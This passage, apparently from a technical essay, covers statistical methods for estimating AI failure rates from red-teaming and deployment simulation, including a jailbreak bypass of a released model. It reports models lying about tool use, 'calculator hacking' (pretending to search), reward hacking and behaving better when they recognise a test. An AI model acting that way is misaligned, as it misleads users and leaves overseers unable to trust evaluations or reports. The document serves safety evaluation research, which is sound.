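These figures depend partly on how close the two hypotheses are. If we compared a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a rate of zero, the ratio for 520 clean prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. That is still weak evidence, and rarer harms would still need more prompts.

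Kaur argues that a test's power to tell safe models from unsafe ones matters more than its size. Suppose a red-teaming campaign has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at a rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign's chance of succeeding against an acceptable model were 85%, the ratio for one failure would be only 0.67, and five failures would provide less evidence than one failure of the original campaign. These success rates are illustrative, not measured.

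To interpret a clean result, testers therefore need to know how often the same procedure succeeds against acceptably safe models as well as unsafe ones. They can measure the success rate on unsafe models by using a model known to have the weakness, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports this rate. Estimating the detected fraction with a growth model requires much the same information.

Testers can also easily overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, not a hundred independent ones. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first expert learned.

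Testing each layer of a system separately can reduce the number of tests needed to support a low estimate of the failure rate. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give an example based on their work on a BMW driving system. Three sensors watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. With a flat prior, their estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

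Some AI models also have several layers of protection, such as training to refuse and separate filters. But an attacker can look for a request that gets past all of them, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because the same inputs are difficult for every program.

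### The 1,000 clean hours of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and reported in the launch post that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". With a flat prior and a constant rate of discovery, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak give a 95% upper limit of one per 333 hours of similar attack. The chance that another 1,000 hours would also produce none is 50%. If 100 people each attacked the released model for 40 hours in its first week, the chance that none of them would find one would be 20%.

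This is far from showing that no universal jailbreak exists, and Anthropic did not claim otherwise. It said in the launch post that complete prevention was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

According to the model's system card, the technical report that Anthropic published about its testing, the bounty's 1,000 hours were an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts in a public competition. That competition targeted Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model with similar safeguards. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of 3 in 100,000 attempts from the public competition and 150 in 100,000 from the private one. How well the lower limit applies to Fable 5 depends on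 how similar the two models' safeguards are. Anthropic also noted that participants could not run highly automated attacks, which real attackers might.

Counting hours may also overstate the evidence if a universal jailbreak takes a long, sustained effort to find. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, needed five days to adapt a single narrower jailbreak to the launch version of the safeguards. If a serious attempt takes 40 hours, 1,000 hours amount to at most 25 attempts, and the 95% upper limit on the chance that such an attempt succeeds is 11%. If the hours came from 500 people who each spent two hours, none of them worked long enough to make a serious attempt.

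A short test by specialists was more revealing. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a way to get the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, its red-teamers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute cautioned that the time taken did not measure how strong these safeguards were compared with others. The result still fits Kaur's argument that the kind of testing matters more than the amount.

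On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related but more restricted Mythos 5 in response to the Amazon researchers' bypass. The law firm Steptoe explains that giving a foreign national access to an export-controlled product counts as an export even inside the United States. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic withdrew both models altogether because it could not check every user's nationality.

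Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. It adds that weaker models could do the same. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, meaning that it worked only for requests that the safeguards block as a precaution. It judged every other Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then to be minor too, and said that nobody had found a universal one. However, the public had been able to use the model for only about three of the 21 days since its release.

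The government treated the bypass as a national security matter. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. The Commerce Department had imposed the controls, but according to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

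The clean record and the bypass are compatible because they concern different failures. The public competition produced no universal jailbreaks, but it produced two that worked on specific, simpler tasks.

| What counts as a failure | Failures in about 1,000 hours | 95% upper limit per 1,000 hours | Chance of another 1,000 hours without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak | 0 | 3.0 | 50% |
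| Any jailbreak that completes a task | 2 | 6.3 | 12.5% |

A still broader definition would include any answer that the safeguards should have blocked. The record was not clean by that standard even before the release, because the UK institute had obtained such answers within hours, so the Amazon report was to be expected. If only universal jailbreaks count, the record was still clean on 30 June.

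Another dispute in the same week also depended on the definition of a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have "liberated" the model shortly after its release. Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. It said that some of the published outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information.

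Anthropic's draft severity scale would probably put the Amazon bypass at its lowest level, but officials did not have the scale on 12 June. The launch post's headline bounty figure also covered only universal jailbreaks, while the two narrower ones were reported in the system card. With a flat prior, those two successes in 1,000 hours imply about three more in the next 1,000 hours of similar attacks if the safeguards stay the same. Officials who had seen that forecast would have had less reason to treat a narrow bypass as a sign that the safeguards had failed.

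## From surviving faults to the rate of harm in use

After 100 hours of testing, about six of the chat model's 12 expected faults remain, or about eight if the analyst estimates the detection rate from the failure times. Neither number is enough to predict how much harm the model will do, because faults differ in how often they cause harmful outputs. At ten million conversations a day, a model with ten faults that each cause a harmful output in one conversation in ten million would produce ten harmful outputs a day. A model with a single fault that causes a harmful output in one conversation in 10,000 would produce 1,000 a day.

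Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also point out that, in ordinary software, ten defects in an obscure configuration menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) calculates that removing 100 faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years lowers a program's failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

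### The operational profile

To estimate the harm from surviving faults, an analyst needs the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions under which a system is used. For a chat model, the profile would include the share of conversations in each language, on each topic and of each length. Let P(x) be the share of uses in which situation x occurs, q(x) the chance that the model produces a harmful output in that situation, and h(x) the average harm from such an output. The expected harm per use is the sum of P(x) q(x) h(x) over all situations.

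The invented figures below show how three faults in the same model would affect two services.

| Situation that triggers the fault | Chance of a harmful output | Share of use, public chatbot | Share of use, coding tool | Failures per million uses, chatbot | Failures per million uses, coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long conversation | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 10 | 200 |
| Rarely used language | 1 in 500 | 2% | 0.1% | 40 | 2 |
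| Request in cipher | 1 in 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coding tool fails four times as often as the chatbot, although both use the same model with the same faults. Accounting for severity can reverse the faults' order of importance. If a cipher failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a failure from either of the other two faults, the cipher fault accounts for most of the expected harm in both services.

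Zhao distinguishes tests for finding faults, which concentrate on difficult cases, from tests for estimating reliability, which must represent use. One campaign can serve both purposes if the analyst reweights the results by share of use. For example, testers might send 1,000 requests in cipher and get 500 harmful outputs. Multiplying that 50% failure rate by cipher's one-in-a-million share of use gives the 0.5 failures per million in the table. But reweighting can't account for situations that nobody tested.

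The profile also has to record more than the topic of each request, because a prompt's format can affect how the model performs. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt format shifted an older Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

### How the rate changes with the user

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how much a model's error rate can depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's tasks were like the first test and the rest were like the second, about 13% of the answers would be wrong. With the proportions reversed, about 41% would be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests, so its error rate would rise only from 11% to 15%. The example uses illustrative mixes and counts wrong answers rather than harmful ones, but the rate of harmful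 behaviour could easily vary as much between users.

An average over all users can therefore hide a high rate for a small group, such as people who write in a language that the safety training barely covered. Zhao recommends stating whose use a claim covers and how certain it is. In his example, a company will accept a customer-support system only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures in its customers' billing conversations is below 2.5%. An estimate of 1.8% with an upper limit of 2.9% therefore does not support acceptance.

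### A worst-case limit from the number of faults

Before release, developers often do not know the rate at which each surviving fault will cause failures. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield derived a limit on the overall failure rate that does not require those individual rates. It works because a fault that causes frequent failures is unlikely to survive a long test, while one that causes few failures adds little to the overall rate if it survives.

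Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of μ per hour, and testers remove it as soon as it causes one. It has a probability exp(−μT) of surviving T hours of testing. A surviving fault adds μ to the failure rate and a removed one adds nothing, so the expected contribution is

μ exp(−μT).

The derivative with respect to μ is (1 − μT) exp(−μT), which is zero when μ = 1/T. At that value, the contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

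N / (eT).

With 12 faults and 100 hours of testing, the limit is 0.044 failures per hour, or one every 23 hours. The table shows why failures of intermediate frequency are the worst case.

| Failures per hour from each of 12 faults | Chance that each survives 100 hours | Expected number surviving | Expected failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 10.9 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 4.4 | 0.044 |
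| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |

The limit applies to an average, so the analyst can use the experts' λ if N is uncertain, but the actual failure rate can exceed the limit. In the middle row, there is a 47% chance that at least five faults survive, which would put the actual rate at 0.05 per hour or more. The limit also does not depend on how many faults the testers found.

How pessimistic the limit is depends on how much the faults differ. In the running example, if testing finds half of 12 equally detectable faults, the failure rate is 0.042 per hour, almost at the limit. If six of the faults are easy to find and six are hard, the rate is 0.02. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that the limit falls to N/(4T), or 0.03 in the example, if failure rates follow an exponential distribution. If the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the original limit is about four times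 too high. They also checked the limit against an experiment on programs with 31 known faults. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum average time the limit implied.

The limit is only as trustworthy as the estimate of N. In *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, Bloomfield and Guerra estimated N from the number of faults that each stage of development introduces and the share that each review catches. They warned that a conservative model may not give conservative results, because its inputs may be too optimistic.

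Imperfect repairs raise the limit. If developers need d failures to diagnose each fault, the limit becomes Nd/(eT), so needing three failures per fault would raise the chat model's limit to 0.13 failures per hour. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which will have been tested for less time than the original ones. A fault introduced at hour 90 has had only ten hours of testing by hour 100 and could add as much as 0.037 failures per hour, nearly the limit for all 12 original faults together.

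The bigger difficulty for AI is that 0.044 is a rate per hour of red-teaming. If ordinary users trigger every fault a thousand times less often than red-teamers do, the limit is 0.000044 failures per hour of use, and a service with a million hours of use a day could have 44 failures a day. But if one of the 12 faults is instead ten times more common in ordinary use than in testing, perhaps because it appears only in conversations that last for weeks, that fault alone could contribute up to 10/(eT). The total limit would then be 0.037 per hour of use, more than 800 times as high. A single conversion factor is therefore unsafe unless the testers have covered every important kind of use.

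### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

The missing mass is the probability that the next use triggers a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, the same ratio used earlier on the invented log. If the observations come from real use, this method needs neither a prior for N nor a separate operational profile.

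To see why the estimate works, suppose one kind of failure occurs in a share p of uses. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n uses is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the estimate on average. It adds p(1 − p)^n to the missing mass on average, which is p times the chance that it has not appeared. The two amounts are almost equal when p is small, but the amount added to the estimate is always slightly larger. The estimate, which sums over all kinds of failure, is therefore a little too high on average.

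The analyst has to specify whether an observation is a harmful output or a test attempt. The earlier figure of 10% came from dividing the four families seen once by the 40 harmful outputs, so it is the chance that the next harmful output will be of a new kind. Dividing by all 2,000 attempts gives the missing mass under test conditions, a 0.2% chance that the next attempt will produce a new kind of harmful output.

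In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas proposed using the estimate to decide when to release software, with reports from beta testers as the sample. They tested it on a simulated program with 20 equally common defects.

| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | How often the estimate was at least as high as the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
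| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

The estimate they call an upper bound is one only on average. With 25 reports, it was too low nearly half the time, so it is not a 95% confidence limit. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that one can calculate a separate margin for sampling error. This margin is especially important when the estimate is zero. That happens if every kind of failure seen in 1,000 conversations appeared at least twice, but a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 had a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

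Some faults also hide others. A coding agent that always crashes at the first step of a task cannot delete the wrong files at the fifth. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that hidden faults cannot affect more users than the fault that hides them, and they apply the estimate only to the current version of the software. Once a developer fixes the crash, users can reach the later steps, so the developer needs new data.

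### Replaying real conversations with the new model

In June 2026, OpenAI published a more direct way to estimate rates of harm. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used past ChatGPT conversations as the operational profile. They took a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and an AI judge to count known ones. Their forecast for each behaviour was the share of replies that showed it. After release, they checked the forecasts by running the same judge on real traffic.

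The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, traffic from outside applications and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of the models' use. It tracked 20 behaviours, including hateful content and lying about the results of a web search.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The published results use the later forecasts. The tests on the three earlier releases were retrospective.

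OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and that errors in the tail could be roughly ten times larger.

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
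| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far a developer can rely on the method.

A simple alternative is to assume that each behaviour will be as common as it was in the previous model. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the registered test did not show that it was more accurate. Many rates had hardly changed, which made the simple forecast hard to beat. Developers most need a forecast when rates change a lot, and the simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

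Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right.

To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations with users. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its simulation more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

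Coding agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools instead. When they gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code and other records, an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without these records. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the difference.

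OpenAI says that the method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The threshold for noticing a new kind of misbehaviour is higher, at about one in 35,000. This figure assumes that the audit finds any new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4. The only new kind of misbehaviour in the period was calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have caught it before release.

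A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in one in 1,000 situations. If it recognises 99% of tests, 10,000 tests will produce an average of 0.1 failures instead of ten. The measured rate will be a hundred times too low, and Bishop and Bloomfield's limit will no longer hold, because the fault is much less likely to appear in testing than in use.

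Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the test, but only 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it labelled as tests came largely from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

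A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how it was being overseen or graded. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

An AI monitor then rated, from 0 to 100, how much these thoughts affected the model's decisions. The average was 51 in the scheming tests and 73 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with less than 0.1 in real and simulated conversations. This is evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour as well as reasoning, though the ratings depend on the monitor's judgement and on the model writing out its reasoning.

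### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers do not have access to ChatGPT's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the resulting forecasts with the rates in real use. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested with this method, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

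WildChat was a poor basis for estimating how agents behave. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely related to agentic work, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they hardly resemble a long coding task. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

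Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies. The 11 models that were also ranked using Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial scenarios to test for serious misalignment, came out in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll do not know why. The WildChat ranking may reflect something that also predicts serious misalignment, or Petri's scores may mostly reflect common, less serious failures. If the second explanation is right, we can learn little from either ranking about the rare failures that matter most in a release decision.

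### Extrapolating to behaviours too rare to observe

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off behind these limits. Tests on realistic prompts show how common a behaviour is, unless it is very rare. One way round this is to measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful output. If a prompt's elicitation probability is 1 in 100,000, a single test will almost certainly record a pass, but other prompts may have a higher probability.

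In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a small test to the most dangerous ones in a much larger deployment. Let p be the threshold such that only one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. They found that −log p tends to follow a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by roughly the same factor. They estimate that factor from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

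For example, suppose the level that one prompt in 100 exceeds is 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and the level that one in 1,000 exceeds is about 1 in 32,000 (10⁻⁴·⁵). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a quarter each time prompts become ten times rarer, the level is about 1 in 2,400 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 340 for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably have produced no harmful output, yet extrapolating from its results suggests that some prompts in a large deployment will produce harmful output fairly often.

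Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a broader set of forecasts of the single most dangerous prompt, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error of a large factor could be small in absolute terms.

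The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. The forecasting method also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, predicting the highest chance of a misaligned answer to within five percentage points on average. A model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it would do in practice.

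These tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating by six, and nobody has checked whether the pattern continues that far. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones.

Later work has not tested extrapolations over much longer ranges. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen harmful requests, but it used 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70%, so the deployment was only a little over twice the size of the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the approach to agents, training them so that their performance on a few tasks better predicts their worst performance on many.

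### Ordinary use and attack

Past traffic is a poor guide to the risk from attacks. Zhao points out that attackers can choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, so this risk need not follow the operational profile. The cipher fault in the first table causes 0.5 failures per million conversations, or five a day in a service with ten million conversations a day. If someone posts the trick online and 10,000 people try it the next day, it will cause 5,000 failures that day.

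Old conversations contain some attacks, but people designed those to get past an older model's safeguards. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt, and OpenAI describes its simulation as a complement to red-teaming.

For attacks, hours of red-teaming are a more natural measure of exposure than conversations. If testers find half the faults in 100 hours and six remain, another 100 hours of similar attacks will expose three more on average, with a 98% chance of exposing at least one. After 1,000 hours, attackers will probably have found all six, even though ordinary users would almost never trigger them. The number of surviving faults is therefore more informative about attacks than about ordinary use, where it is a poor measure of risk.

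The harm from attacks then depends on how many times attackers use each fault before the company blocks it. If they find three faults and use each one 200 times, they will get 600 harmful outputs. Blocking each fault after 20 uses would reduce that to 60. A company deciding on a release therefore needs a rate of harm per million conversations for ordinary use, and a separate forecast for attacks that includes how quickly it can detect and stop them.

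## When testers adapt and tests are not independent

The forecasts so far assume that each hour or attempt is independent of the others and equally good at exposing faults. This is seldom true of red-teaming, where many tests are near-copies of others, and testers share their findings and improve with practice. These three factors distort the estimate in different ways.

### Tests that resemble one another

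Suppose a team writes 20 harmful requests and has a program reword each one 50 times. If the model's response depends only on the request, not its wording, all 50 variants of a request will get the same result, so the 1,000 tests provide no more information than 20 would.

Usually the wording matters to some extent. The correlation ρ between two variants of the same request is 1 if they always get the same result and 0 if their results are unrelated. For n tests in groups of m, the effective sample size is

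n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Statisticians call the denominator the design effect. With groups of 50 tests and a correlation of 0.5, it is 25.5, so 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 39 independent ones. The last column of the table gives the rule-of-three bound for the effective sample size.

| Correlation between variants | Effective number of tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate if all 1,000 are clean |
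|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 671 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 15% |

The formula describes how much an estimated failure rate varies, and it can understate the evidence from tests that find no failures. If the failure rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for proportions, 1,000 clean tests with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 90 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3.3%, still 11 times the limit for independent tests.

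Adding more variants hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of variants of the same 20 requests can be worth more than 40 independent tests. Running ten variants of each of 100 requests also takes 1,000 tests, but these are worth 182 independent ones.

An analyst can estimate the correlation, ρ, from the test results. If p is the share of all tests that produce harmful outputs, and c is the share among variants of a request that has already produced one, then ρ = (c − p)/(1 − p). For example, if p is 2% and c is 51%, ρ is 0.5.

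Estimates of the design effect can be very uncertain. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), 277 test runs reused the same pools of recorded sessions. The estimated design effect was 2.92, which makes the runs equivalent to about 95 independent ones. But the design effect could have been as high as 7.5, which would make them equivalent to only 37.

### When doubt about independence matters

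If testing has produced no failures, the analyst has none from which to estimate how correlated the tests are. The analyst can only judge how likely it is that the tests are correlated and check whether doubt about their independence changes the conclusion. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out how to do this with conservative Bayesian inference.

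In their model, every test has the same overall chance x of failing, but the chance is λ if the previous test failed. (This λ is unrelated to the expected number of faults.) The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is larger, failures tend to come in clusters, and so do successes. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of passing all its tests, however many there are.

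Salako and Zhao proved that if an analyst assigns any probability to positive correlation between tests, clean tests will eventually drive the worst-case confidence in the system towards zero. Their theorem requires a full prior for the failure rate, but in their companion paper on correlated tests they extended the analysis to experts who can state only a few beliefs.

We can apply this to the experts who were 90% sure that testers would trigger a severe failure at most once every 10,000 hours. The company wants to claim at most one every 1,000 hours. If each hour counts as one test and there is a 1% chance that the hours are positively correlated, the worst-case confidence after t clean hours is approximately

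0.9 exp(−0.0001t) / [0.9 exp(−0.0001t) + 0.09 exp(−0.001t) + 0.01].

This formula differs from the earlier one in its final term, 0.01, which represents an unacceptable system whose tests are perfectly correlated. That term does not shrink as clean hours accumulate.

| Clean hours | Worst-case confidence if the hours are independent | With a 1% chance of positive correlation | The same, if the experts are 90% sure the failure is impossible |
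|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
| 50,000 | Over 99.99% | 38% | 98.9% |

Confidence in the third column falls because even a system that meets the experts' target has less than a 1% chance of running for 50,000 hours without a failure, while an unacceptable system with perfectly correlated tests has a 99.9% chance. In practice, tests could be correlated in this way because they were all too easy or because the judge was missing the failures, and more of the same testing cannot rule out either explanation.

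Assuming independence does little harm when the test is short, as the first row shows, or when the failure might be impossible, because a perfect system would produce a clean record of any length. A general-purpose chat model will always have some faults, but it might be incapable of a particular severe behaviour. Negative correlation, which could arise if testers alternate between hard and easy tests, makes no noticeable difference when the record is clean.

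Assuming that tests are independent can be very optimistic in other cases. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper limit on its failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. Allowing a 0.35% probability of positive correlation between tests raises the limit to 1 in 10.

A few failures can help, because an isolated failure in a long run of successes shows that the tests are not perfectly correlated. Confidence can then again rise towards certainty, but this takes much more testing, especially if two failures occur in a row.

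A red team's attempts are almost certainly positively correlated. If the experts in the example thought positive correlation even 10% likely, hours of testing without a failure could not raise the worst-case confidence above about 90%. The analyst therefore has to group related attempts into larger trials, such as one per request or per tester, until the trials are plausibly independent. In Salako and Zhao's model, each test depends directly only on the one before it, and the correlation stays fixed, so the model cannot represent testers who learn.

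### Comparing what two teams found

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works for faults. Suppose one red team finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the faults, its 8 faults imply a total of 20. In general, the estimate is

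N = (faults found by the first team × faults found by the second) / faults found by both.

Together the teams have found 14 different faults, so about six remain. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small counts, gives a total of 18.8. Its 95% interval runs up to 27, so as many as 13 faults could remain.

The comparison also provides the detected fraction F that a growth model needs. The first team found half of the second team's faults, and the second found 40% of the first team's. If the teams worked independently, the chance that at least one of them would find any given fault was 70%. With F = 0.7 and 14 faults found, the gamma prior from the running example gives five remaining faults, close to the estimate of six from the overlap alone.

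Sharing information makes the overlap larger and the estimate smaller. If the first team tells the second about three more of its faults and the second reproduces them, the second list grows to 11 and the overlap to seven. The estimated total falls from 20 to 15.7, and the estimated number still to be found falls from six to fewer than two, although neither team has found a new fault.

Teams that never speak to each other can have the same problem if they use the same methods. Suppose two teams test a model with 20 faults. Each team has a 70% chance of finding each of the ten faults that methods known to every red-teamer can expose, and a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten. On average, each team finds eight faults, five of which the other team also finds. This gives an estimated total of 12.8 faults (8 × 8 / 5), with fewer than two still undiscovered. In fact, an average of nine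 remain, about eight of which the common methods rarely find.

Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one team tests only images and the other only text, they may find no faults in common, which would make the estimate infinite.

The result is also sensitive to how the teams match their findings. If one of the four shared faults is really two different faults, the overlap is three, the estimated total rises to 26.7, and the number remaining almost doubles, from 6 to 11.7.

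Theodoro's study, published in November 2026, tested the method on a related problem, counting the actions of AI agents that some or all of the logs had missed. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, and partway through each run Theodoro shut down, for 15 to 45 seconds, the software that delivered their logs. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions, which was between 316 and 353. Of the three available records, two were activity logs, which tended to lose entries during the same outage. The third was the system's final state, such as the files and messages the agent had left behind.

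The 95% interval from comparing the activity logs with the final state contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, most of them because the laptop running them had gone to sleep or was low on battery. Counting those as misses would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average.

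Theodoro lists six conditions for a reliable count. The first is that no exact counter is available, since otherwise there would be nothing to estimate. The table shows the other five. Its figures for a record of a different kind come from the live runs, and the rest come from simulated losses.

| Condition | How often the 95% interval was right when it held | When it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts can match records exactly | 95% | 40% |
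| The logs list every action separately | 95% | 76% |
| One record is of a different kind | 97% | 4% |
| That record shows the actions both logs lost as often as it shows the rest | 95% | 19% |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 95% | 57% |

An analyst cannot tell from the output which row applies. In the fourth case, the intervals were barely wider than when the method worked. Theodoro concludes that the analyst has to check the conditions by examining how the system works.

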